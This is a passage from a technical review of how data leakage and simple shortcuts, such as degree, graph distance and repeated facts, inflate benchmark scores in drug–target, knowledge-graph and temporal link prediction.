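Chatterjee and colleagues then applied VecNet to 346 viral and human proteins involved in COVID-19, none of which were in its training data. They checked 128 of its highest- and lowest-ranked pairs with docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein's three-dimensional structure. The software confirmed 74 of the 84 top pairs. The median binding energy was −7.65 kcal/mol for the top pairs and −3.0 for the bottom ones (more negative values mean stronger binding).

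The difference in medians is better evidence than the count of 74, because Chatterjee and colleagues set the docking cut-off for binding at −1.75, which at least half of the bottom pairs also met. The ranking was also less reliable near the top, where a laboratory would start. In the preprint, the correlation between predicted probability and binding energy is −0.51 overall, but only −0.17 among the top 20 predictions.

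The experimental evidence was weaker. The 50 ligands with the highest average predictions included two approved drugs, anidulafungin and cyclosporine, that had suppressed the virus at low concentrations in earlier laboratory work. Two successes out of 50 are hard to judge without knowing how many a random list of drugs would contain. A drug can also suppress the virus without binding the protein the model predicted.

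Chatterjee, Ravandi and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-driven negative sampling enhances generalizability in protein–protein interaction prediction*, extended the idea to pairs of proteins, for which databases record very few tests that found no interaction. A model that used only the proteins' degrees had an AUC of 0.87 on this task. From the ten million pairs that this model rated least likely to interact, they chose as negatives those with no path of three links between them. The method finds plausible non-interactions, but it favours proteins with few links, which makes the negatives easier to recognise by degree. Testing on unseen proteins prevents a model from looking up their degrees, though it could still learn which protein families are well studied.

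### Remembered ligands

Some models predict how strongly a protein and ligand bind from a measured three-dimensional structure of the two together. This input includes the contacts between the two molecules, so a model's failure to use them is harder to justify.

Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, examined six such networks. Each input graph had edges within the protein, edges within the ligand and interaction edges between them. The researchers used EdgeSHAPer to estimate how much each edge contributed to a prediction, then counted how many of the 25 most important edges were of each type.

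In five of the networks, ligand edges made up 60% to 70% of the top 25 edges and interaction edges made up 21% to 28%. In the sixth, GC-GNN, the shares were 45% and 44%. According to the University of Bonn's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the networks mainly relied on chemically similar ligands memorized in training and how strongly those had bound, regardless of the protein. Simpler methods could make predictions of the same quality.

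This resembles the new-protein test above, where a ligand's past record alone gave an AUC of 0.77. Ligand edges could also matter for legitimate reasons, since some properties of a molecule affect its binding to many proteins. But a network that relies on ligand edges has little basis for distinguishing two proteins that bind the same ligand differently.

Some networks used the interactions more when binding was strong. In GC-GNN, EdgeSHAPer showed the share of interaction edges rising from 34% for weakly binding pairs to 52% for strongly binding ones, and a second explanation tool showed a similar rise, from 41% to 58%. The two tools gave conflicting results for other networks, such as GIN, where EdgeSHAPer showed a rise from 17% to 30% and the second tool showed a slight fall. GC-GNN is therefore the clearest case of a network that learned something about the contacts, but its predictions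 were no more accurate than the others'.

### Leakage in biomedical knowledge graphs

Biomedical knowledge graphs combine drugs, proteins, diseases and other entities, often from several databases. One of their main applications is drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. For this task, a link prediction model has to complete triples of the form (drug, indication, disease).

Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage on the performance of knowledge graph*, tested ten models on three such graphs. In ShepherdKG, a graph for diagnosing rare diseases, the overlap test for redundant relations found nothing, but preparing the graph for the models introduced a leak. Three of its relations, which link pairs of drugs, diseases or proteins, have no direction, but most embedding models expect one. A common solution is to store each link a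 second time under a reversed name. A random split then puts reversed copies of many test links in the training data, as in FB15k.

Removing the twins from training changed the MRR as follows:

| Model | With leakage | Without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| ANALOGY | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| HolE | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| TransE | 0.23 | 0.22 |

ComplEx was the best of these five with the leak and the fourth best without it. On links between diseases, ComplEx and ANALOGY had an MRR of up to 0.6 with the leak and below 0.1 without it. The overall scores of the three graph neural networks changed by at most 0.006, and the best of them, GCNmax, scored 0.46 without the leak. The general pattern was the same on the other two graphs, BioKG and Hetionet. The leak didn't consistently help any model predict drug indications, which had no twins.

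Merging databases can create copies that are harder to spot. The Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph (DRKG) combines six databases and recent literature into 5.87 million triples with 107 relation types. Madeddu, Testa and colleagues (2026) found in *VitaGraph* that DRKG often had several names for the same relation and several identifiers for the same entity, including 2,508 redundant identifiers for compounds. After standardising the names, they removed 842,262 duplicate triples, about 14% of the original graph.

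Suppose a drug appears twice in a graph, once under its DrugBank identifier and once under its PubChem identifier, and both entries are linked to the same gene. If one link is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can infer the test link from its near-identical copy. A search for repeated triples would miss the duplicate unless someone had first matched the identifiers.

Madeddu and colleagues counted every form of overlap and found that 65.5% of DRKG's test links between proteins had a counterpart in the training data. The share was 18.7% for a task they call drug repurposing, which actually predicts links between compounds and genes. Links between drugs and side effects had no leakage because they all came from one database.

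Madeddu and colleagues attribute most of the performance on DRKG to leakage, but their results don't establish this. For links between proteins, cleaning lowered one graph neural network's AUC from 0.924 to 0.859 but raised another's from 0.885 to 0.893, and scores varied by several hundredths between runs. They acknowledge in the 2025 preprint *VITAGRAPH* (Madeddu, De Carlo and colleagues) that the leak prevents a fair comparison. All their models were graph neural networks, which Brière and colleagues found to be much less sensitive to leaked twins than ComplEx, so a small effect would not be surprising.

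### From the test set to rare diseases

Brière and colleagues also checked whether the models predicted indications from degree alone. They reassigned diseases among the indication triples at random, so that every drug and disease kept its number of indications, and retrained the models. On ShepherdKG, RESCAL's MRR for indications fell from 0.27 to 0.02, so degree could not explain its predictions. But on BioKG, GCNmax had an MRR of 0.54 with the real indications and 0.50 with the shuffled ones. It predicted links with no medical meaning almost as well as real ones, perhaps from degree or some other structure that survived the shuffle.

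RESCAL's result is compatible with the success of the network-only baseline in binding prediction, because the baseline was tested with the AUC, which is much easier to score well on than the MRR. In *KG-bench*, a 2026 benchmark for drug repurposing, a graph neural network with no information about the nodes reached an AUC of 0.82. Nodes in true links had an average degree of 58.2, compared with 14.7 for nodes in the negative examples.

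The most serious problem appeared when Brière and colleagues tested the models on rare-disease drug indications from Orphanet, a curated database, after removing any that were already in the graphs. On ShepherdKG, RESCAL ranked the right answer in the top ten for 46% of the ordinary test queries and 3.1% of the 829 Orphanet indications. On BioKG, GCNmax's MRR fell from 0.54 to 0.002.

One reason is that the Orphanet drugs and diseases had fewer known indications in the training data. All the models did better on ordinary test links when the drug or disease had more than ten known indications. To simulate this shortage, Brière and colleagues hid every indication of some drugs, or of some diseases, while keeping their other links. RESCAL's MRR fell from 0.27 to 0.16 for those drugs and to 0.09 for those diseases.

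Even these harder tests overestimated performance on rare diseases, since RESCAL never exceeded 0.016 on Orphanet. A lack of known indications therefore can't fully explain the poor results. Rare diseases may also differ in their other links, or the graph may lack the facts that connect them to their treatments.

### How a graph's structure affects the score

Scores from different biomedical graphs are hard to compare because links are easier to predict in some graphs than in others. Cattaneo, Bonner and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Graph Topology in the Performance of Biomedical Knowledge Graph Completion Models*, trained four embedding models on five biomedical graphs and FB15k-237. Predictions were more accurate when the right answer had many links of the same relation, as Shomer and colleagues had found on FB15k-237, but less accurate when the entity in the query had many. A drug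 that affects hundreds of genes has many correct answers, and the ranking counts any that are missing from the graph as mistakes.

Models got high scores on links between genes in two of the graphs, PharmKG and OpenBioLink. Most of those links were symmetric, and the models had probably seen the reverse link in training. When the reverse link was missing from training, symmetric links were harder to predict than others.

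In Hetionet, drug–disease links looked easy to predict partly because only 91 diseases appear as answers. A model that ranked those 91 above all other candidates, but in random order, would have an MRR of about 0.06. With 5,000 possible diseases, random ranking would give 0.002.

Cattaneo and colleagues found that models trained on Hetionet, which has about 2 million triples, consistently predicted links better than models trained on PharMeBINet, which extends Hetionet to 16 million. They tested both sets of models on the same links with the same candidates, for eight relations, and the difference remained even with embeddings of the same size. They suspect that many of the additional links were irrelevant to the task and made the embeddings worse.

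### Matching the test to the use

A false positive in drug discovery wastes an experiment or possibly a series of them. Suppose a team tests RESCAL's top ten candidates for each of 100 queries. Based on the model's ordinary test score, the 1,000 experiments would find the known answer to 46 queries, but based on its Orphanet score, they would find only three. A false negative is harder to notice because nobody tests the pair, so a possible treatment stays unknown.

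The shortcut also determines which proteins these errors affect. Chatterjee and colleagues found that DeepPurpose's most confident false positives involved proteins with a high degree ratio, and its false negatives involved proteins with a low one. A laboratory that followed the predictions would keep testing proteins with many known ligands and neglect the rest. Even when a prediction is correct, the molecule may bind a disease-related protein without treating the disease.

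How much a test score says about these costs depends on what will be new when the model is used:

| Use | New to the model | Links to hide for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Find more targets for a well-studied drug | Only the pair | Individual pairs |
| Screen existing drugs against a newly found viral protein | Protein | All links of some proteins |
| Predict the targets of a newly made molecule | Molecule | All links of some molecules |
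| Find a new molecule for an unstudied protein | Both | All links of some proteins and some molecules |
| Repurpose drugs for an untreated disease | The disease's indications | All indications of some diseases |

*Towards a more inductive world for drug repurposing approaches* (2023) defines the first three splits for drug–protein networks and notes that most models it assessed had been tested only on a random split. *MOTIVE* (2024), a drug–target dataset, provides a random split as well as splits with unseen drugs or unseen targets.

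Testing on pairs in which both the molecule and the protein are new requires a lot of data. If researchers set aside 20% of the molecules and 20% of the proteins, only 4% of the possible pairs combine a new molecule with a new protein. Another 32% have only one new member and can't be used for training or for this test. The small test sets may be one reason why DeepPurpose's score varied so much more on new pairs (±0.074) than on known ones (±0.004).

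Splitting the data by date shows how often each situation arises. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) trained on links recorded up to 2022 and reserved later ones for testing. Of the 5,001 later drug–protein links, 1,199 (24%) involved a drug or protein with no link in the training data. The study moved these into the training set on the grounds that its models' predictions for them would be guesses. Its test score therefore covers only new links between known drugs and proteins.

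A test can be easy even when all of a molecule's links are hidden during training, because chemists often make series of nearly identical compounds. If one compound is in the training data and a similar one is in the test set, a model can predict the second compound's links from those it memorized for the first. A stricter test would put each family of similar molecules, and each family of similar proteins, entirely in either the training set or the test set.

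## Graph distance in tests on unseen entities

Hiding all of a protein's links stops a model from looking up its past record. Inductive benchmarks for knowledge graphs extend this idea to the whole graph. A model trains on one graph, then predicts missing links in a second graph that shares no entities with the first.

Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2019), in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning*, introduced the first widely used benchmarks of this kind. They argued that embedding models store information about particular entities and may not learn rules that hold for all entities, such as that people usually live where their spouse lives. That rule still applies in a graph of new people and cities, where the vectors memorised for the old ones are useless. Their own model, GraIL, uses only the structure around the two entities in question, so they reasoned that it could succeed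 only by learning what the relations imply.

### How the test graphs are made

Most inductive benchmarks are pairs of graphs cut out of an existing one, such as FB15k-237 or WN18RR. *InGram* (2023), which added test sets with new relations as well as new entities, describes the procedure:

1. Pick a few seed entities at random.
2. Add their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours, taking at most 50 per entity at each hop.
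3. Keep the triples that link these entities. They form the training graph.
4. Remove the training entities from the original graph.
5. Repeat the first three steps on what is left to get the test graph, and hide some of its triples as test queries.

For one set, the training graph grew from ten seeds to 4,659 entities, and the test graph grew from twenty seeds in the remainder to 2,624. When answering a query, the model can use the test graph's visible triples, which are its only information about the new entities.

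### A baseline that ignores relation names

Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested a baseline called personalised PageRank (PPR). A random walker starts at the entity in the query. At each step it jumps back to the start with probability α, and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

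$$\mathrm{pr}_s = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\alpha)^k\, W^k x_s$$

Here W is the matrix of step probabilities, and x is a vector with 1 at the start node s and 0 elsewhere. Longer walks count for less. If α is 0.15, the factor (1 − α)^k is 0.72 for two steps and 0.44 for five. The method needs no training and does not use the names or directions of the relations.

Suppose a test graph has four entities in a row. Maria was born in Athens, Athens is in Greece, and Greece uses the euro. The hidden triple is (Maria, nationality, Greece). With α at 0.15, the four scores satisfy

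$$m = 0.15 + 0.425a, \quad a = 0.85m + 0.425g, \quad g = 0.425a + 0.85e, \quad e = 0.425g$$

and the solution is 0.30 for Maria, 0.36 for Athens, 0.24 for Greece and 0.10 for the euro. Leaving out Maria herself, the correct answer ranks second of three. The ranking would be the same if the query asked for Maria's favourite food.

This baseline should do badly on a knowledge graph, and on the original FB15k-237 it does. The table gives Hits@10, with averages calculated from the results for individual sets:

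| Test | Best trained model | PPR |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, original | 66.6% | 2.7% |
| Four sets cut from it, new entities | 66.2% | 42.7% |
| Four sets cut from it, new entities and relations | 29.6% | 21.4% |
| WN18RR, original | 59.9% | 46.2% |
| Four sets cut from it, new entities | 73.4% | 66.0% |

The high score on the original WN18RR probably comes partly from its symmetric relations, because a reverse triple in the training data makes the two entities direct neighbours.

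Shomer and colleagues report that, across 18 inductive sets, PPR scored on average 25% to 29% below the best trained model. They divided each gap by the mean of the two scores and counted PPR's one win, 22.5% to 14.6%, as a shortfall. Relative to the best model's score, PPR's average shortfall was 15% on sets with new entities and 22% on sets that also had new relations.

High-degree entities don't explain the result. Ranking candidates by degree alone gave a Hits@10 of 2% to 23% on the table's eight sets with new entities, compared with 38% to 77% for PPR.

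### Why cutting a graph separates right from wrong answers

The distance between two entities is the number of links on the shortest path between them. For each dataset, Shomer and colleagues compared the average distance from the query entity to the correct answer with the average distance to wrong answers. Across 25 datasets, the gap between the two correlated at 0.87 with PPR's Hits@10. The gap was 0.46 links on FB15k-237 and averaged 2.42 on the datasets derived from it that contain new relations.

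The gap widened because wrong answers moved further away, while correct answers stayed at about the same distance. The four-entity example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original graph also contained Germany, where Maria lives and which uses the euro. The five entities would then form a ring, with Greece and the euro both two links from Maria and both scoring 0.145. If Germany goes into the training graph and is lost from the test graph, Greece is still two links from Maria, but the euro is now three links away, and Greece's score is more than twice the euro's.

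In real graphs, correct pairs survive the cut more often because more short walks connect them. In one dataset taken from FB15k-237, correct pairs had three times the PPR score of wrong pairs at a distance of two links, and more than four times the score at three links.

Changing the settings of the procedure doesn't solve the problem. Shomer and colleagues varied the number of seeds and the cap on neighbours, producing 51 new datasets from FB15k-237. PPR reached a Hits@10 of 31% with the standard settings. The best alternative reduced this to 17%, still far above the original 2.7%. It also left a training graph of about 7,600 triples instead of 92,000.

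### Partitioning the graph instead

To remedy this, they split the graph using spectral clustering and the Louvain method, two standard ways to find groups of nodes with many links inside each group and few between groups. They then chose groups whose properties resembled those of the whole graph, and used one for training and the others as separate test graphs. Separating such groups removes few links, so distances within each group change little.

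| Original graph | PPR Hits@10: original, old sets, new sets | Distance gap: original, old sets, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 46.2%, 66.0%, 45.1% | 4.1, 6.3, 3.2 |
| CoDEx-M (from Wikidata) | 9.0%, 21.1%, 11.2% | 0.20, 0.78, 0.24 |
| FB15k-237 | 2.7%, 21.4%, 10.8% | 0.46, 2.42, 0.48 |

The FB15k-237 row compares sets with new entities and relations, and the other two compare sets with new entities only. Partitioning brought the distance gap on FB15k-237 almost back to its original value, but PPR still scored four times as high as on the original, so average distance doesn't fully explain PPR's score. The WN18RR average combines two new test graphs with very different PPR scores, 66.2% and 24.0%.

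The trained models' scores changed less consistently:

| Model, Hits@10 | WN18RR, old to new | FB15k-237, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| NBFNet | 72.2% to 52.5% | 24.8% to 26.9% |
| RED-GNN | 70.6% to 50.3% | 25.0% to 27.5% |
| InGram | 49.9% to 23.0% | 29.6% to 22.0% |
| Neural LP | 67.6% to 26.4% | 16.2% to 20.0% |
| NodePiece | 29.8% to 17.2% | 5.0% to 3.9% |

The average relative fall for these five models was 43% on WN18RR but only 1.5% on FB15k-237, where three of them improved. The published averages, 40.6% and 9.5%, also include PPR. Shomer and colleagues conclude that removing the shortcut has a large negative effect on performance. That is plausible for WN18RR, although the new graphs also differ from the old ones in size and content. On FB15k-237, PPR's score halved while the scores of NBFNet and RED-GNN rose slightly, which suggests that distance contributed little to those two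 models' scores there.

### Foundation models and a second shortcut

A foundation model for knowledge graphs is trained once and then applied to graphs with new entities and relations. The best known is ULTRA, introduced in 2023. It turns each relation into a node of a second graph and links two relations if they share an entity, for example because the tail of one is the head of the other. ULTRA learns from these patterns and never uses the relations' names. *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a family and a company. If "son of" occupies the same position in the family graph as "mentor of" in the company graph, a model can apply what it learned about the first relation to the second.

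Shomer and colleagues tested ULTRA on their partitioned sets, retraining it without the original graph so that it could not have seen the test triples. On the two FB15k-237 test graphs, its Hits@10 was 69.6% and 64.5%, compared with 9.1% and 12.4% for PPR and 27.5% and 33.3% for the best of the other trained models. ULTRA's predictions on these graphs clearly involved much more than distance.

These tests may still have involved little reasoning about relations. *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion* (Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues, 2026) found that cutting a graph into training and test graphs also makes common answers more common. "Actor" accounts for 20.7% of profession triples in FB15k-237, but 66.2% in one of the test graphs cut from it. Each profession is an entity and can't be in both the training and test graphs, so people in the test graph lose any profession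 that was put in the training graph. Ranking professions by frequency gave an MRR of 0.43 on the full graph and 0.85 on that test graph.

Their baseline counts four kinds of regularity in the visible part of the test graph:

- how often an entity is the answer for a relation
- how often it is the answer for entities that also have some other relation, such as "film director" for people who have directed a film
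- how often it is the answer for entities that share a particular fact, such as "makeup artist" for winners of a visual-effects award
- how often one relation between two entities comes with another, or with its own reverse

Each candidate gets the score of the most reliable rule that supports it. The baseline never follows a path of more than one link, and it runs in less than six minutes per dataset on a laptop.

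Pradel (2026), in *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, simplified the model. Pradel rewrote each graph so that every fact became a node linked to its head, its tail and a nameless node for its relation. An ordinary graph attention network can process any graph in this form. Pradel trained one for 30 minutes on a single graph of 4,245 triples, less than a hundredth of ULTRA's training data. On 40 inductive sets, it had an average MRR of 0.356, compared with 0.373 for ULTRA run with the same evaluation code. On the 12 sets from Teru and colleagues, it scored 0.546 and ULTRA scored 0.522.

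Both studies cover the same 25 older sets, 12 from Teru and colleagues and 13 from *InGram*, so their averages can be put side by side:

| Method | Training data | Average MRR |
|---|---|---|
| TRIX, a successor to ULTRA | three graphs | 0.462 |
| ULTRA, published scores | three graphs | 0.447 |
| Counting baseline | none beyond the test graph | 0.440 |
| Graph attention network | one small graph | 0.434 |
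| ULTRA, rerun by Pradel | three graphs | 0.430 |

The 0.017 difference between the two ULTRA rows is due only to software, so most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Counting within the test graph scores nearly as high as a foundation model, so a high average on these sets is weak evidence that the model has carried knowledge of relations from one graph to another, although it could have.

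Researchers still use these older sets. *Flock* (2025) reports results on the sets from *InGram*, and *KGPFN* (2026), like earlier work, tests on 57 graphs, 41 of them inductive. None of Pradel's 40 sets comes from partitioning. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it reports results on both the older and the partitioned sets.

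Switching to the partitioned sets would weaken the distance shortcut, but the counting baseline would still perform well. Supplementary results from the University of Mannheim compare that baseline with ULTRA on seven of the new test graphs. ULTRA's Hits@10 was one to five percentage points higher on six graphs, and the baseline's was four points higher on the seventh. The baseline scored 64.4% and 59.6% on the two FB15k-237 graphs.

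Meilicke and colleagues argue that the rule against shared entities should be reconsidered. A new product usually belongs to an existing category, and a new protein may interact with known ones. A test that attached new entities to an existing graph would be closer to these cases, and it wouldn't require removing most professions from a graph of people.

### Whether a model uses the shortcut

PPR's high score shows that distance is enough to answer many test queries, but NBFNet and ULTRA might answer them another way. Two methods that each get 43 of 100 queries right might have all 43 in common or none. Even if they get the same 43 right, one could be using distance and the other a valid rule about relations.

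Some trained models evidently don't make full use of shortcuts. The counting baseline beat the best pre-ULTRA models on 23 of 27 older sets, and a model that fully exploited the same counts would have done at least as well as the baseline. But on the partitioned Hetionet graphs, NBFNet reached a Hits@10 of 72.8% and 77.2%, compared with about 3% and 2% for PPR, so NBFNet must have learned something other than distance.

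There is more direct evidence that GraIL uses graph distance. It receives each node's distances to the two entities in the query as input. When Teru and colleagues replaced these distances with a constant, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.917 to 0.821 on a dataset drawn from FB15k-237. But the distances also identify the two query nodes, which GraIL needs in order to apply any rule, so the drop can't all be attributed to the shortcut.

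NBFNet and ULTRA could exploit distance easily. They send signals outwards from the query entity for a fixed number of steps, typically five or six in NBFNet. Every entity beyond that range has the same default state, so giving that state a low score rules out all distant candidates. Pradel's network failed to do this on one test graph that contained five entities with no links. It ranked those five above every other candidate in all 1,194 queries, although PPR would have given them a score of zero. Its training graph had no isolated entities, so it had never learned to score them.

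A direct test would keep a graph's links in place but shuffle the relation names among them. PPR's score would not change. If a trained model's score barely changed either, the model wasn't using the relations. A large drop would show that it needed them. It would also help to report results separately for queries where some wrong answers are as close to the query entity as the correct one, because distance can't identify the correct answer there.

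## Repeated facts in forecasts of future links

A fact can last for a few years, like a football contract, or recur, like a state visit. A temporal knowledge graph records when each fact holds by adding a time step to its triple, as in (Marta, plays_for, Umeå IK, 2005). Some models predict missing facts at times the graph already covers, as Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion*, while forecasting models predict facts at future times.

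A forecasting model receives every fact up to step n and answers queries such as (Marta, plays_for, ?, n + 1) by ranking all entities. The test facts come after the training facts, which prevents the leaks that random splitting causes. But many future facts repeat earlier ones, and a model can predict those by looking up the earlier facts.

### A baseline that only repeats

In *History Repeats Itself*, Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a baseline that needs no training. Its simplest version gives a triple a score of 1 if it has occurred before and 0 if it hasn't. In their example, the Brazilian footballer Marta played for four clubs between 2001 and 2009, so all four tie with a score of 1 when the baseline predicts her club for 2010.

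Scoring each triple by how recently it occurred breaks the tie. If 2001 is step 1 and 2010 is step 10, a triple last seen at step k can score k/10. Marta's latest club, Los Angeles Sol, then scores 0.9, and Umeå IK, which she left a year earlier, scores 0.8.

Recency works less well for a relation such as winning the Bundesliga, the German football league. VfL Wolfsburg won in 2009, but Bayern Munich had won five of the nine titles since 2001. The baseline therefore adds up the weights of all the steps at which a triple occurred:

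$$\psi(h,r,t) = \frac{\sum_{k:\,(h,r,t,k)\in G} w(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} w(k)}$$

Here G is the graph so far and w(k) is the weight of step k. With w(k) = k/10, the nine weights total 4.5. Bayern won at steps 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8, which gives (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4.5 = 2.3/4.5 ≈ 0.51. This is higher than Wolfsburg's 0.9/4.5 = 0.20, and Bayern did win in 2010.

In their experiments, Gastinger and colleagues used weights that shrink by a factor of 2^λ with each step into the past, and chose λ for each relation on validation data. If λ is 0, only the number of occurrences matters. If λ is 1, the latest occurrence outweighs all earlier ones together, and Wolfsburg would rank above Bayern, with 0.50 to 0.35.

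The earlier components don't help with a player who has no record, so the last one scores each answer by its share of all the relation's facts. This is the common-answer rule from the currency example. Umeå IK is the answer in four of the nine facts about Marta's clubs, so it gets 0.44 for any newcomer. This component usually has a weight of 1% or less in the final score, so it mainly breaks ties and ranks triples that have never occurred.

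### Comparison with 11 trained models

Gastinger and colleagues compared the baseline with 11 published methods on five datasets. The ICEWS datasets and GDELT record political events reported in the news, while YAGO and WIKI contain yearly facts such as club memberships.

| Dataset | Test facts seen before | Seen one step before | Baseline, MRR | Best trained model, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 92.7% | 92.7% | 0.909 | 0.892 |
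| WIKI | 87.0% | 85.6% | 0.815 | 0.823 |
| GDELT | 64.9% | 2.2% | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| ICEWS14 | 52.4% | 10.5% | 0.372 | 0.474 |
| ICEWS18 | 50.4% | 10.8% | 0.287 | 0.337 |

The baseline came first on GDELT and YAGO and third on WIKI. On the two ICEWS datasets, most of the trained models beat it.

The high shares for YAGO and WIKI result partly from how the datasets store facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TKGB* that both turn a fact with start and end dates into a separate copy for each year. Marta's four years at Umeå IK become four facts, and predicting each of the last three only requires copying the previous year's fact.

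Newer models have narrowed or closed the gap with the baseline. In a later comparison in *CountTRuCoLa* (Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2025), the neural model CognTKE reached an MRR of 0.832 on WIKI, above the baseline, and 0.906 on YAGO, just below it. The baseline still had the highest MRR on GDELT.

### What the trained models miss and what they add

On YAGO, most of the gap between the baseline and the trained models came from playsFor and isAffiliatedTo, the two relations that nearly duplicate each other in YAGO3-10. To examine the models' errors, Gastinger and colleagues looked for queries where the correct answer had also been correct a year earlier but a model's first choice had never occurred. They found 34 such errors for Timetraveler, 149 for xERTE, 286 for CEN and 525 for RE-GCN.

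Some errors were absurd. For a query about who plays for Derby County, Timetraveler predicted the Baseball Ground, a stadium. In 147 of its 149 errors, xERTE returned the entity in the query, for example by predicting that John is married to John. When CEN and RE-GCN were wrong, they usually still predicted a real club.

These 525 errors explain at most 1.3 of the 8.7 percentage points by which RE-GCN's MRR trails the baseline, since YAGO has about 40,000 test queries. In many of its other errors, RE-GCN may have ranked an older answer above the current one. Either way, it failed to learn a simple rule that fits most of its training data, much as the embedding models of 2015 failed to exploit all of FB15k's inverse triples.

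The trained models' advantage on ICEWS14 must come from something other than exact repetition. Results from CountTRuCoLa, a rule learner that extends the baseline, suggest what that is. With only rules about repeated triples, it had an MRR of 0.356. Adding rules based on earlier links of a different kind between the same two entities raised the MRR to 0.428. One such rule is that a politician who has expressed an intent to meet someone may later consult them. Adding the other rule types raised the MRR to 0.450. But on WIKI, the repetition rules alone did as well as all the rules together, with an MRR of 0.826.

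### EdgeBank and harder negatives

Two years before the recurrency baseline, Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in graphs without relation names, such as records of emails or flights. Neural models had near-perfect scores on many of these graphs. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, they compared five such models with EdgeBank, a baseline that stores every link it has seen and predicts that the same pairs will be linked again. EdgeBank beat complex models on several of the 13 datasets, including those for song listening, company emails and trade between countries.

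EdgeBank did well partly because the negatives were easy. The usual test keeps the source of a true link and picks a random destination, and the resulting pair has rarely been linked before. If EdgeBank has stored a share p of the true test links and a share q of the negatives, its AUC, with ties counting as half, is

$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

With 80% of the true links and 1% of the negatives in memory, this gives 0.895. Poursafaei and colleagues compare the random test to predicting that no plane will fly between the North and South Poles this week. Predicting whether a regular commuter flight will be cancelled would be more useful.

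They therefore proposed historical negatives, pairs that had a link during training but don't have one at query time. EdgeBank has stored all of these pairs, so q is 1 and the AUC in the example falls to 0.40. A second version of EdgeBank deletes links older than a fixed period. If it stored 70% of the true links and 30% of the negatives, its AUC would be 0.70. In the experiments, the version with unlimited memory did much worse on historical negatives, while the version that deletes old links beat all five neural models on five datasets.

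They also proposed inductive negatives, which are pairs that were first linked during the test period but are not linked at the moment of the query. (Some later papers use the term differently. *Base3* (2025) describes them as pairs that include a node not seen in training.)

The harder negatives also changed the ranking of the neural models. CAWN had been the best on most datasets with random negatives, but it did much worse on the song and email data with the harder ones. Its results had also correlated most closely with EdgeBank's, which suggests it relied heavily on memory, although five models are too few to show a general pattern.

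Historical negatives are also biased. In the example above, a rule that always prefers pairs with no previous link would score 0.60 without any information about the future. Testing on both random and historical negatives is more informative than testing on either alone, because random negatives reward memorising past links and historical negatives can penalise it.

### Answers from the future in a related benchmark

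The Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB), a widely used collection of datasets, includes node affinity prediction, a task related to but distinct from link prediction. The model predicts how a node's future activity will be divided among other nodes, such as how a user's listening will be spread across music genres. Simple rules that repeat or average a node's past results have often beaten neural networks on this task. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* that some of this success came from information about the future.

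On three of the four datasets, the correct answer for a given date describes activity on a single day about five days later, but the test software gave the model that answer right after the given date. For example, a model making a prediction on 10 March about 15 March has already received the answer dated 9 March, which describes 14 March. If it repeats that answer, it is forecasting one day ahead instead of about five.

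The fourth dataset, on trade between countries, had a different leak. The software gave models all of a year's trade before testing them on how that year's trade was divided. A program that only added up the trade got a perfect score of 1.000, which fell to 0.855 when Wang and colleagues removed the leak.

The table shows scores with and without the leak on the other three datasets. The metric, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks the largest shares first. NAVIS, the leading learned model, can use either past answers or past links.

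| Method | Music genres | Reddit | Crypto tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest answer | 0.357 to 0.311 | 0.369 to 0.308 | 0.430 to 0.362 |
| Moving average of answers | 0.509 to 0.476 | 0.559 to 0.531 | 0.508 to 0.451 |
| NAVIS, past answers | 0.527 to 0.501 | 0.569 to 0.549 | 0.513 to 0.439 |
| NAVIS, past links | 0.520 to 0.520 | 0.552 to 0.552 | 0.444 to 0.444 |

NAVIS with past answers was the best of these four on every dataset before the correction and on none afterwards. NAVIS with past links was then best on the music and Reddit data, and the moving average was best on the token data. The correction lowered the moving average's score by only 5% to 11%, so most of the benefit of repeating the past was real. Wang and colleagues did not audit TGB's link prediction datasets, but answers can't be released early there because each target is a link with its own date.

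### Whether repetition is a shortcut

Past facts are available to anyone making a forecast and remain informative, whereas the inverse triples in FB15k would be missing when someone used the model to fill a real gap. *Learning from History* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that over 80% of the events in 24 years of ICEWS records had occurred before, and gave this as a reason to build a model with one component that copies past answers and another that considers every entity. If the aim is to make as many correct predictions about next year as possible, copying is a good method, and a model that copies badly will forecast less well.

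Repeating past facts becomes a shortcut when researchers treat the resulting score as evidence that a model can predict new events. A rule that repeats last year's facts could get 93% of YAGO's test facts right while missing every player's transfer to a new club.

The standard test also hides some failures of copying. A query about Marta's club in 2010 already reveals that she will have one, so the model never has to recognise that a career has ended. When Zhang and colleagues tested this ability directly, most models were close to chance at distinguishing entities that would be active from once-prominent ones that were now inactive. In another test, which used facts with end dates, the embedding model TNT had a Hits@10 on daily political data of 63% for answers that were still valid and 73% for expired ones. Several other models ranked both kinds low, so they also failed to pick out the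 valid answers.

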